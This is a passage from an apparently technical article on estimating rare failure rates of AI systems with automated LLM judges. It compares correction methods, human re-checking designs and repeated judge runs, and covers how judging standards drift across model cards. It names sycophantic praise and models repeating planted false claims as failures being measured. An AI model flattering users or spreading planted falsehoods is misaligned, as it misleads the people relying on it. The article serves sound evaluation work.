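The formula gives a negative failure rate when the observed rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, which happens often when failures are rare. For example, with a true failure rate of 0.1% and a very large judged sample, the observed rate is 1.089%. The estimate is then negative whenever the judge flags 11 or more of the 1,000 acceptable calibration outputs. The expected number is 10, so this happens about 42% of the time.

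A negative estimate is a sign that the data cannot distinguish the true rate from zero. Testers usually replace it with zero, which makes sense for a single result but biases an average upward. If many teams ran this test and replaced negative estimates with zero, their results would average about 0.2%, twice the true rate. Anyone who plans to combine results should keep the negative values.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) ran into this limit when measuring how often two reviewers of a paper made the same criticism, using reviews of 82 scientific papers by people and AI models. GPT-5.4 judged 65,704 pairs of criticisms, and the researchers tested it on 164 pairs that they had labelled by hand. It recognised 61 of the 70 matching pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, an estimated false-alarm rate of 3.2%. The researchers therefore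 set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%.

| Who wrote the two criticisms | Observed matches | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0% to 7.7% |
| A person and an AI model | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction barely changes the highest rate but cuts the lowest by almost half. The interval for two people reaches zero even though the judge examined nearly 20,000 such pairs, because three false alarms in 94 pairs are consistent with false-alarm rates from about 0.7% to 9%.

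The calibration set also had no pairs written by two people, and Kim and colleagues call it plausible but untested that the judge's error rates apply to such pairs. In 27 of the 94 non-matching calibration pairs (29%), the two criticisms concerned the same part of the paper, which makes them easier to mistake for a match. Only about 9% of non-matching pairs written by two people had this overlap. If all three false alarms came from pairs with this overlap, the false-alarm rate for pairs written by two people would be about 1%, and the corrected rate would be 5.8% instead of 3.4%.

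### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The same problem caused a public dispute in medicine during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus, and 50 tests (1.5%) were positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county and correcting for test errors, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had antibodies. That number of people was 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases, which implied that the virus killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than many had feared.

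The team estimated the false-alarm rate from results for 401 blood samples without antibodies. Two had tested positive, a rate of 0.5% with a 95% interval from about 0.06% to 1.8%. The top of that interval is above 1.5%, so false alarms alone could have produced all 50 positive results.

The team later assembled 13 sets of antibody-free samples, which produced 16 false positives among 3,324 samples. The false positive rate was again 0.5%, but the interval narrowed to about 0.3% to 0.8%. At that rate, about 16 of the 50 positive results would be false and the rest real.

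That conclusion depends on the test having the same false-positive rate everywhere. One of the 13 sets had no false positives in 1,102 samples, and another had 4 in 150. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, let the test's error rates vary from set to set, so that Santa Clara could have its own rate. They found the resulting intervals too wide to confirm or rule out the study's claims about unreported infections.

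An AI judge's false-alarm rate can vary with the share of acceptable outputs in each batch that resemble failures. Pooling several calibration sets gives a narrow interval for the average false-alarm rate, but the rate for the next batch can fall outside it.

### Testing whether the rate is below a limit

A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether its failure rate is below some tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this. It starts by assuming that the system fails at least as often as the tolerance allows, and passes the system only if the judge flags too few outputs for that to be believable. The test aims to keep the chance of passing an unsafe system to about 5%. It has four steps:

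1. Estimate the judge's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f from a calibration set labelled by people.
2. Calculate the observed rate to expect from a system exactly at the tolerance α, which is e = f + (s − f) × α.
3. Subtract a safety margin to get the critical threshold.
4. Run the judge on a large sample, and pass the system if the observed rate is below the threshold.

The threshold is

e − 1.645 × √[e(1 − e)/n + α² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × f(1 − f)/m₀]

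The square root combines the same three sources of uncertainty as the Rogan–Gladen variance. Fewer calibration labels widen the margin, which makes it harder for the system to pass.

The paper's main illustration uses a tolerance of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs. A tolerance of 0.1% is much harder to test. Suppose the judge catches 90% of failures, has a false-alarm rate of 1% estimated from 1,000 acceptable outputs, and labels a very large sample. A system exactly at the tolerance should then have an observed rate of 1.089%. The margin is about 0.52 points, so to pass, a system's observed rate must be below about 0.57%. Even a system that never fails can't pass, because false alarms alone would give it an observed rate of 1%.

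To give that flawless system an even chance of passing, the tester would need to shrink the margin to 0.089 points, using about 34,000 labelled acceptable outputs. An 80% chance would take about 77,000. If people could label outputs without error, the tester could skip the judge and have them label 3,000 outputs directly. Finding no failures would show that the rate is below 0.1%, and a flawless system would always pass this test. For a system that fails on 0.05% of outputs, an even chance of passing takes about 135,000 calibration labels with the judge, or about 9,200 direct labels without it.

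Nearly all of this data is needed to estimate the false-alarm rate. If the tester already knew that the rate was exactly 1%, the flawless system would have an even chance of passing after about 37,000 judged outputs, with no human labels. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap", and none of the practical methods they tested closed it.

They also derive the condition under which their test is more likely to pass a safe system than direct labelling with the same number of human labels. For a system near the tolerance, when failures are rare, the condition simplifies to

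false-alarm rate < sensitivity × (2 × sensitivity − 1) × true failure rate

A judge that catches 90% of failures therefore needs a false-alarm rate below about 0.07% to be useful at a true failure rate of 0.1%. The example judge's false-alarm rate is 14 times this limit, though the judge would easily meet the full condition at a tolerance of 25% and a true rate of 20%. Lee and colleagues reach a similar result for estimation. At a true rate of 0.1%, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and acceptable outputs must be right more than 99.9% of the time before its corrected verdicts beat human labels.

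The 5% limit on wrongly passing a system is approximate. The proof relies on a normal approximation and allows for an extra error that shrinks as the samples grow. Feng and colleagues warn that the normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or the calibration set is extremely small, and they suggest exact binomial bounds as a possible remedy.

### Prediction-powered inference

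Prediction-powered inference starts from human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as a general way to combine a few reliable measurements with many cheap predictions. People label a random sample of the system's outputs, and the judge labels the same sample and a much larger one. The tester measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate on the shared sample and applies that correction to the large one:

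estimate = judge's rate on the large sample − (judge's rate − human rate on the shared sample)

Suppose the judge flags 1.09% of the large sample. On the sample that both the judge and people labeled, the judge flags 1.15% and people find failures in 0.12%. The judge overstates the rate there by 1.03 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the failure rate is 1.09% − 1.03%, or 0.06%.

This method doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, and it is unbiased however bad the judge is. But the shared sample has to represent the traffic under test. A calibration set would bias the result if it contained extra failures or came from a system on which the judge makes different mistakes.

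The correction also adds noise when false alarms far outnumber failures, because the number of false alarms in the shared sample varies by chance. A tuned version, called PPI++, reduces this noise by giving the judge a weight:

estimate = human rate on the shared sample + weight × (judge's rate on the large sample − judge's rate on the shared sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves the judge's verdicts out of the estimate. The best weight depends on how closely those verdicts follow the human labels. In the example it is about 0.08, which gives an estimate of 0.115%, close to the human figure of 0.12%. Fiedler calls this graceful degradation because a poor judge adds little to the estimate but does not make it unusable.

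With a very large judged sample, the tuned method reduces the variance of the human-only estimate by a share equal to the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels:

squared correlation = (s − f)² × θ(1 − θ) / [p(1 − p)]

When failures are rare, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels is close to the judge's sensitivity times its precision. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, the example judge catches 90% of failures, but only 8% of its flags are real, so the squared correlation is about 0.9 × 0.08, or 0.07. Using the judge therefore reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 7%, so 9,300 labels with the judge are as informative as 10,000 without it.

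Even this small saving depends on having enough human labels to estimate the weight. If people label 1,000 outputs and find no failures, the calculated weight, estimate and standard error are all zero. Under the version of the tuned test that Feng and colleagues use as a comparison, the system would then pass at a tolerance of 0.1%, although by the rule of three the labels only support an upper limit of 0.3%. A system that fails on exactly 0.1% of outputs would produce no failures in 1,000, and therefore pass, about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

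### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, by finding the three values that make the observed counts most probable. It uses both the outputs that people labelled and those that only the judge labelled. With few human labels, the estimated error rates for the judge can be implausible.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit each error rate in the search to a range calculated from the human labels, wide enough to contain the rate with 75% probability. A second version groups the outputs by the judge's stated confidence and estimates the rates separately for each group, because judges tend to make more mistakes on some kinds of output than on others.

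They tested the method on an old, small model's classifications of toxic comments and on an early chatbot's unsafe answers. The basic version reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that don't use groups. The version with groups reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, and the largest gains came when human labels were scarce. Both models were weak, so they probably failed far more often than one time in a thousand.

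The limits reduce random error but can introduce bias if they exclude the true value. Shen and colleagues show that, when failures are rare, nearly all of this bias comes from a wrong false-alarm rate. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, a one-point error in the assumed false-alarm rate biases the estimate about 1,000 times as much as a one-point error in sensitivity. With a very large judged sample, assuming a false-alarm rate of 1.1% instead of 1% would lower the estimated failure rate by about 0.11 points, so a true rate of 0.1% would be estimated as zero or less.

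Limits based on the data give little protection at this scale. If the judge flags 10 of 1,000 acceptable outputs, the 75% range for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.7% to 1.5%, and the width of that range is eight times the failure rate in question. Tighter limits would need outside evidence about the judge, such as a large earlier calibration on similar outputs.

### How the estimators compare

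*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares most of these methods mathematically. With large samples and pass-or-fail labels, tuned prediction-powered inference and unconstrained maximum likelihood are equally precise, and no standard method can do better without further assumptions. The original form of prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise of the four.

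The table applies the paper's variance formulas to a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs. It shows how many randomly drawn human labels each method needs to match the precision of 10,000 human labels used alone, assuming the judge can label an unlimited number of outputs.

| Method | True rate 10% | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
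| Tuned prediction-powered inference, or maximum likelihood | 2,000 | 5,800 | 9,300 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | 2,100 | 10,900 | 100,000 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2,500 | 13,600 | 126,000 |

At a true rate of 10%, every method saves at least three quarters of the labels needed with human labeling alone, and the choice of method makes little difference. At 0.1%, the original form of prediction-powered inference needs ten times as many labels as human labeling alone, and Rogan–Gladen needs nearly 13 times as many.

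The published experiments cover much higher rates. *Efficient Inference* simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The researchers also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models, using human labels for a tenth of the comparisons. The true figures were all close to 50%. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for the tuned method and maximum likelihood, 35 to 44 for the original method, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen.

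Human labels alone can be more precise than Rogan–Gladen even at these higher rates. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on similar comparisons of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise estimate than human labels alone. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

These rankings assume that the human-labeled outputs are a random sample of the traffic under test. If the tester has only an older calibration set with a different share of failures, the more precise methods can be biased, and Rogan–Gladen may be the only usable one. The tuned method is the better choice for a tester who can label fresh outputs, with exact intervals when the sample contains only a few failures.

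### When direct labelling is cheaper

Correction saves many labels when real failures make up a large share of the judge's flags. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, it saves 7% of labels if the judge's false-alarm rate is 1%. It would save 43% if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.1%, and 81% if it fell to 0.01%. Improving the judge therefore helps far more than choosing a better correction formula.

A very low false-alarm rate can also make it unnecessary to correct for false alarms. They only add to the count, so the observed rate divided by the judge's sensitivity is an upper limit on the true rate, apart from sampling error, even if the false-alarm rate is unknown. If a judge catches at least 80% of failures and flags 0.05% of a very large sample, the true rate is at most about 0.06%.

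A large calibration set can also be worthwhile if it is reused for many systems. Giving one flawless system an even chance of passing takes 34,000 calibration labels, while testing a system directly takes 3,000, so sharing the calibration set requires fewer labels in total once there are at least 12 systems. But this only works if the judge's false-alarm rate varies between systems by no more than a few hundredths of a percentage point, and Fiedler found far larger differences between models.

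For a single system with a failure rate near 0.1% and a judge with a false-alarm rate near 1%, direct labelling requires less human review than Rogan–Gladen and only slightly more than the best alternative. Calibrating the judge on ordinary traffic means reviewers read only the outputs it flags, about 340 in 34,000. But if those outputs come from the system under test, the reviewers have already identified the real failures among the flags, so the tester can count them without estimating a false-alarm rate.

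### Errors in the reference labels

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose reviewers label 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are real failures. They catch 90 of the failures and wrongly label 0.2% of the acceptable outputs, about 200, as failures. Their labels give a failure rate of 0.29%, almost three times the true rate of 0.1%. Prediction-powered inference adjusts the judge's count to match the reviewers' labels, so with enough data it also gives 0.29%.

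The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the same wrong answer, though the reason is less obvious. If the judge's mistakes are independent of the reviewers', the judge flags 81 of the 90 real failures that the reviewers found and 2 of the 200 acceptable outputs that they mislabelled as failures. Its sensitivity therefore appears to be 29% instead of 90%, while its false-alarm rate still appears to be about 1%. With these figures and the observed rate of 1.089%, the formula gives 0.29%, because it corrects the judge's rate to match the reviewers' labels, including their mistakes.

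Reviewers who miss failures make the corrected rate too low. If they raise no false alarms but overlook 30 of the 100 failures, every method will converge on 0.07% instead of the true 0.1%. The corrected rate also depends on how reviewers classify borderline cases.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that, in safety work, human disagreement makes the reference labels noisy, and suggest that future methods treat the true label as unknown. The Dawid and Skene method already does this, but it cannot correct mistakes the reviewers share.

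## Re-checking flagged outputs and sampling the unflagged ones

Instead of correcting the judge's count with a formula, testers can have people read the flagged outputs and count the real failures among them. The judge also misses some failures, so people have to read some unflagged outputs as well. This two-stage design works as follows:

1. The judge labels every output.
2. People adjudicate the flagged outputs, either all of them or a random sample.
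3. People adjudicate a random sample of the unflagged outputs.
4. The tester multiplies each group's failure rate by the group's share of all outputs and adds the results.

As a formula:

true rate = share flagged × failure rate among checked flags + share unflagged × failure rate among checked unflagged outputs

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the same estimator to groups of outputs based on a model's stated confidence. The estimate is valid if people draw outputs at random within each group and the weights match the group sizes. A poor judge makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

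Suppose the judge from the earlier examples, which catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, screens a million outputs with a true failure rate of 0.1%.

| | Real failures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Unflagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Reviewers have to read about 12 flagged outputs for every real failure they find. If they read all the flagged outputs and make no mistakes, they confirm 900 failures, or 0.09% of all outputs. The other 100 failures are among the unflagged outputs, about one in 9,900.

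### Dividing the reading between the two groups

When people label a random sample of outputs, this judge reduces the number of labels needed by only about 7%, because about 99% of the labels go to unflagged outputs. The two-stage design reduces the number far more because people label a larger share of the flagged outputs, which are about 800 times as likely to be failures as the unflagged ones.

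Suppose reviewers can read 13,890 outputs. If they choose them at random, the standard error of the estimated number of failures is about 270. If they read all 10,890 flagged outputs and 3,000 unflagged ones, it falls to about 180. The best split is about 3,200 flagged and 10,700 unflagged outputs, which lowers it to about 106. A random sample would need about 89,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

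Reading every flagged output is therefore not the most efficient way to estimate the failure rate, though it makes sense for developers who want to fix each failure. The reduction in human reviews also depends on how well the groups separate failures from acceptable outputs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) used different sampling rates for groups where a model predicted human ratings well and groups where it predicted them badly, which reduced human reviews by at most 12.9%.

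Testers who have a risk score instead of a yes-or-no flag can give higher-scoring outputs a greater chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking its policies. Pinterest gives every item some chance of selection and weights each sampled item by the inverse of that chance. Over a year of daily use, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

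Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate worse. In a simulation, moderate use of the score narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. Much heavier use made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with moderate use, because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

A language model labels most of Pinterest's sample, so the estimate still includes that model's false alarms. If the rate suddenly rises, experts re-check the violations that affect it most before Pinterest accepts the increase as real. Dobi and colleagues report that the false alarms are usually borderline and rarely harmless.

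### Reviewers who confirm false flags

If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 9,990 false alarms in the example, they add about 500 mistaken confirmations to the 900 real failures, which raises confirmed flags from 0.09% to 0.14% of all outputs. To keep the wrongly confirmed flags below a tenth of the real ones, reviewers would have to confirm fewer than 0.9% of the false alarms.

Reviewers may also tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 medical notes written by three commercial AI products. AI models proposed 5,898 possible errors, and a panel of two models rejected any it could reasonably dispute, leaving 618. Clinicians then reviewed samples of the kept and rejected errors without knowing which were which. One physician accepted 20 of the 21 that the panel had kept and all nine that it had rejected. An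 independent clinician accepted all 12 kept errors and all four rejected ones.

The panel had rated the rejected errors in these samples as important, so many of them may have counted as real under a less strict standard. But Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the results whether the flags were accurate or clinicians accept any flag they are shown.

Testers can measure this tendency by hiding decoys among the flags. A decoy is an output that looks like a failure but that experts have already found acceptable. If reviewers confirm 25 of 500 decoys, they wrongly confirm about 5%, with a 95% interval from about 3.3% to 7.3%. At those rates, reviewers would wrongly confirm about 330 to 730 of the 9,990 false alarms. If the decoys are easier to judge than the real false alarms, the estimate will be too low.

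A second reviewer can also re-read the 1,400 confirmed flags. If this reviewer makes mistakes at the same rate as the first, and independently, the number of wrongly confirmed flags falls from 500 to about 25. The number will fall by much less for borderline outputs, because two careful reviewers can both wrongly confirm the same one.

Re-checking can also show that the judge was right and the reference label was wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tempted models to repeat a planted false claim, and a judge flagged some answers that had avoided it. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found a different error in 22 answers and a labelling mistake in two. They could not settle the last one.

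### Failures among the unflagged outputs

If reviewers find no failures in 3,000 unflagged outputs, then by the rule of three, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.1%. That would be nearly 1,000 missed failures, more than the judge caught. Even with perfect reviewers, the true overall rate could be from 0.09% to about 0.19%. Finding no failures is also the most likely result in the example, because a sample of 3,000 will contain none of the 100 missed failures about 74% of the time.

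If the sample contains one failure, it represents about 330, because reviewers read only one in 330 of the unflagged outputs. This raises the estimate from 900 failures to 1,230. An acceptable output wrongly labeled a failure adds the same amount. If reviewers make this mistake on 0.2% of acceptable outputs, they will mislabel about six in the sample and add about 2,000 failures to the estimate. Since there are so few apparent misses, experts can examine each one at length before counting it.

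Published checks of unflagged material are often very small. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that one of the researchers read 29 unflagged conversations and found mistreatment in four (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%). The conversations were clustered, not drawn independently. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. The team struggled to find 100 confirmed violations, so the estimates of sensitivity had wide intervals.

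A second classifier can help reviewers find outputs that are more likely to be failures. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, studied how social media platforms could estimate the share of violations that their moderation catches. In their simulations, the estimate required fewer human labels when trained classifiers first sorted the content into groups for sampling.

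Suppose a second judge selects 1% of the unflagged outputs in the example, and these contain 80 of the 100 missed failures. If reviewers read 1,000 of the selected outputs and 2,000 of the rest, the standard error falls from about 180 failures to about 100. But the upper limit on missed failures rises, because finding no failures in 2,000 of the remaining outputs is still consistent with nearly 1,500 failures there. Any type of failure that neither judge can recognise will also be in that group.

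### Audits that checked both groups

*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) checked a benchmark of 508 questions that ask a model to write a database query. An AI audit had examined answers to 203 of the questions and flagged 73 for a suspected defect in the benchmark's reference query. Two experts reviewed all 73, along with random samples of the other questions, without knowing which group each came from.

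| Group | Questions | Checked | Found defective | Estimated defects in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 | 40 |
| Examined but not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 26 |
| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 | 23 |

The estimates add up to 89 defective queries, or 17.5% of the benchmark, with a 95% interval from 12.2% to 22.8%. Counting only the confirmed flags would have given 7.9%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the group that the AI audit never examined, where the experts found three defects, which scale up to an estimated 23.

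*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used a similar check in a census of software servers that connect AI models to outside tools. A program searched the code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Kraishan then hand-labelled 294 of the program's findings, 42 from each of seven types, and 120 files in which it had found nothing.

Of the sampled findings, 56% were real. Precision ranged from 17% for code that might let an attacker run commands to 93% for software components with no fixed version. The sample gave every type equal weight, so 56% is not the program's precision across the census. Weighting each type by the number of servers affected gives about 68%. Kraishan corrected each type separately, which lowered the share of servers with a serious weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

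Two of the 120 unflagged files contained a real weakness that the program had missed, a rate of 1.7% (95% interval 0.5% to 5.9%). The program found nothing in at least 244,000 files. If the 120 files were typical of these, about 4,000 of them contain a weakness (95% interval about 1,200 to 14,000). The program reported only 4,719 findings, many of them false, so it may have missed more weaknesses than it found.

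Within the hand-labelled sample, the program caught at least 94% of the real weaknesses of every type. That calculation counts each unflagged file once, although each represents about 2,000 files. Kraishan doesn't claim that the figure applies to the whole registry, and describes the corrected rates as lower bounds because the correction removes false alarms but doesn't add missed weaknesses. One person assigned all the labels and treated undecidable cases as false alarms.

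### How MagicSchool reduced its false alarms

Checking flags takes a lot of work per confirmed failure when nearly all of them are false. Over six months, MagicSchool's judges made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. Rohlfs and colleagues had a second model re-examine every reported failure, and in 94% of cases it did not corroborate the problem. The remaining 8,400 or so are about 0.3% of the evaluations. The second model can also make mistakes, and because it checked only reported failures, it could not find any that the judges had missed.

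Precision on the synthetic test cases rose from 0.6% to 48.9% after the team required up to five runs to agree, changed some of the judge models and softened the instructions. Much of the final precision comes from easy judgements. Thirty of the 43 confirmed flags were for truncated or malformed responses, and the two judges that check for these problems raised no false alarms. The other 19 judges raised 58 flags, and 13 of them (22%) were confirmed.

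Requiring repeated runs to agree probably accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When the team increased the number of runs from one to three for three of the judges, with the instructions unchanged, flags fell by about 40% on average. Five of the final judges use a single run. The team's records suggest that the new instructions mattered most, but the team did not test the three changes separately.

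### Why repeated runs reach a floor

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs and its errors are independent from run to run, three runs will all flag the same acceptable output only once in a million. In practice, some outputs mislead a judge every time. Let h be the share of acceptable outputs that always mislead it, and r the chance that it wrongly flags any other acceptable output on a given run. If k runs must all agree, then

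false-alarm rate = h + (1 − h) × rᵏ

Suppose h is 0.3% and r is about 0.7%, so that a single run has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Requiring two runs to agree lowers the rate to 0.305%, and requiring three lowers it to 0.300%, but more runs cannot lower it below 0.3%. The million outputs would then yield about 3,000 false alarms and at most 900 real failures, so precision cannot exceed about 23%. Requiring three runs to agree also loses real failures, as requiring three human reviewers to agree does.

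Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much information repeated runs add. Seven open-weight models each judged 250 answers ten times under three sets of instructions. On the part of the test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten runs carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent runs. According to their fitted model, even unlimited runs would carry no more information than two independent ones.

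These results also mean that the Dawid and Skene method cannot treat ten runs of one judge as ten reviewers. Zhang and Martinez tried a method of this kind in 42 combinations of model, instructions and test set. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels. With one added parameter for the correlation between runs, 90% of the intervals contained the human-label rate on the balanced part of the test.

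Repeated runs still help with random errors. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four judges ten times each, with their versions fixed and randomness set to the minimum. Verdicts changed on 0.13% of items for the most stable judge and on 5% to 10% for the least stable. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), requiring three runs to agree before accepting a proof raised one judge's agreement score from 0.851 to 0.888, but another judge did no better than its best single run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, concluded that repeating runs makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

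Panels of different models have a similar limit, because models share many of their errors. Even when all nine models tested by Kohli gave the same verdict, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Adding weaker models to a panel of judges sometimes provides more independent evidence than adding another strong one. Hossain and colleagues found that six frontier models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of a panel of three frontier models (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

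### Checking that judges still catch severe failures

Changes that reduce false alarms can also make a judge miss real failures. To check for this, Rohlfs and colleagues built a set of 570 synthetic severe failures, with 12 to 79 cases for each judge. Before the changes, the judges caught 73% to 100% of their cases, and afterwards every judge caught all of them. The team rejected one version of the student-safety instructions because the judge using it passed a response that answered a distressed student's academic question but ignored the distress.

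This check can expose a badly weakened judge, but it can't show how many real failures the judges miss. Catching 12 out of 12 cases is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%, and catching 79 out of 79 with one as low as 95.4%. The team also kept only cases that both people and several AI judges agreed were clear failures, which removed the borderline and hard-to-recognise failures that a judge is most likely to miss.

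Rohlfs and colleagues say that the result does not estimate the share of all failures caught. To estimate that share, people would have to read outputs that the judges passed. After the changes, 2,410 of the 2,482 test cases had no flags. Finding no failures in a random sample of 300 of these would show that at most about 24 of the 2,410 were failures. Production traffic would need a much larger sample. The team had earlier included random production cases in its tests, but these contained too few real failures to be useful.

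### Softer instructions change what counts as a failure

MagicSchool's judge for sycophancy, or excessive praise, could originally fail a response for containing three overly flattering phrases close together. The new instructions require at least five such phrases for this kind of failure, and the praise must also dominate the response and visibly displace its educational content. A response with four such phrases can fail under the old instructions and pass under the new ones, which would lower the measured failure rate even if the product had not changed.

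Fox and colleagues measured how much a model's instructions can change the share of errors it confirms. They gave one model the same 1,295 possible errors in medical notes with two different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any error it could reasonably dispute, and 79.0% when told to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Adding a second model and a tiebreaker under the first instruction raised the share of possible errors confirmed by only one percentage point, to 10.3%.

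A narrower standard can be the right choice if the old one flagged answers that nobody wanted to change. To tell whether new instructions narrowed the standard or reduced the judge's mistakes, testers can run the old and new instructions on the same outputs and have people review the ones where the verdicts differ. If an output fails the old written standard but passes the new one, the definition has changed. If it is acceptable under both standards but only the old judge flagged it, the new judge has corrected a false alarm.

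## Keeping the standard of judgement fixed over time

MagicSchool changed its instructions on purpose, but a standard can also shift without anyone deciding to change it. Either way, the measured failure rate can change while the system stays the same.

The standard of judgement can change over time for four common reasons. A developer may rewrite the policy, or reviewers may start to read the same words differently. Someone may replace the judge model or edit its prompt. Users may also start asking different questions, which changes how many outputs are borderline and in what way.

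In the earlier example, 0.1% of a system's outputs are clear failures and 2% are borderline, and the judge labels a quarter of the borderline cases as failures. The table changes one thing at a time and keeps the rate of clear failures at 0.1%.

| Cause | Change | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.60% |
| Policy | A new rule makes half of the borderline outputs failures | 1.35% |
| Reviewers | They flag a fifth of borderline outputs instead of a quarter | 0.50% |
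| Judge | A new judge also wrongly flags 0.2% of acceptable outputs | 0.80% |
| Mix of outputs | Borderline outputs rise from 2% to 3% | 0.85% |

Each of these changes moves the observed rate at least as much as eliminating every clear failure would. The last row differs because users really are receiving more doubtful answers. If a hospital gives its nurses access to a chatbot, for example, the chatbot will get more questions about lethal doses and so give more doubtful answers, even though it answers each question as it did before.

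### A judge upgrade at MagicSchool

The pass rate from MagicSchool's judge for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day when a vendor upgraded the model behind the judge. Rohlfs and colleagues report that it took real time to investigate and confirm that the measurement had changed, not the product.

When the pass rate falls after a judge is upgraded, a quick check is to run the new version on outputs the old one already graded. If the pass rate falls on those outputs too, the upgrade caused the drop.

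The MagicSchool team could hardly overlook a fall of 86 points. But if an upgrade raises a judge's false-alarm rate from 1.0% to 1.1%, it adds about 100 flags in 100,000 outputs, roughly as many as if the true failure rate had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%. A tester could easily mistake the extra flags for a small decline in safety.

### Changes to developers' own tests

AI developers often revise their safety tests, and some warn readers about it. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it refined its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives and updated the test questions, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier model cards. The *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and the *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card include the same notice.

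The safety and tone results for Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from its predecessor's by 0.02 to 0.33 percentage points. Adding up such differences across successive model cards doesn't give a long-term trend, because the tests changed between cards. Google DeepMind also reviewed the flagged losses by hand and found that most were false positives or not egregious, so a slightly different grader could have changed these small results.

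According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company replaced its test for influence operations, such as networks of fake accounts, with 16 new scenarios and updated the judging criteria. Under the new criteria, partial help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the model does not complete the request. The new scenarios also include less obvious forms of manipulation. If a model scores worse on this test than an earlier model did on the old one, the stricter criteria or the harder scenarios could explain the difference.

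The card also says that older models' results differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". In the Claude app, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of single harmful requests and Fable 5 on 0.46%. An update that changed the verdict on one response in a thousand could move either figure by 0.1 percentage points, ten times the difference between the two models. Comparing the models within this card is therefore safer than comparing either with a figure from an older card.

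These tests need updates to catch new dangers, but each update makes it harder to tell whether an old danger has become rarer. In an earlier card, Anthropic described its tests of longer conversations as "not intended as static benchmarks", because it expands them as new kinds of misuse appear. For the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic also added policy areas and replaced some prompts to keep up with changing policy.

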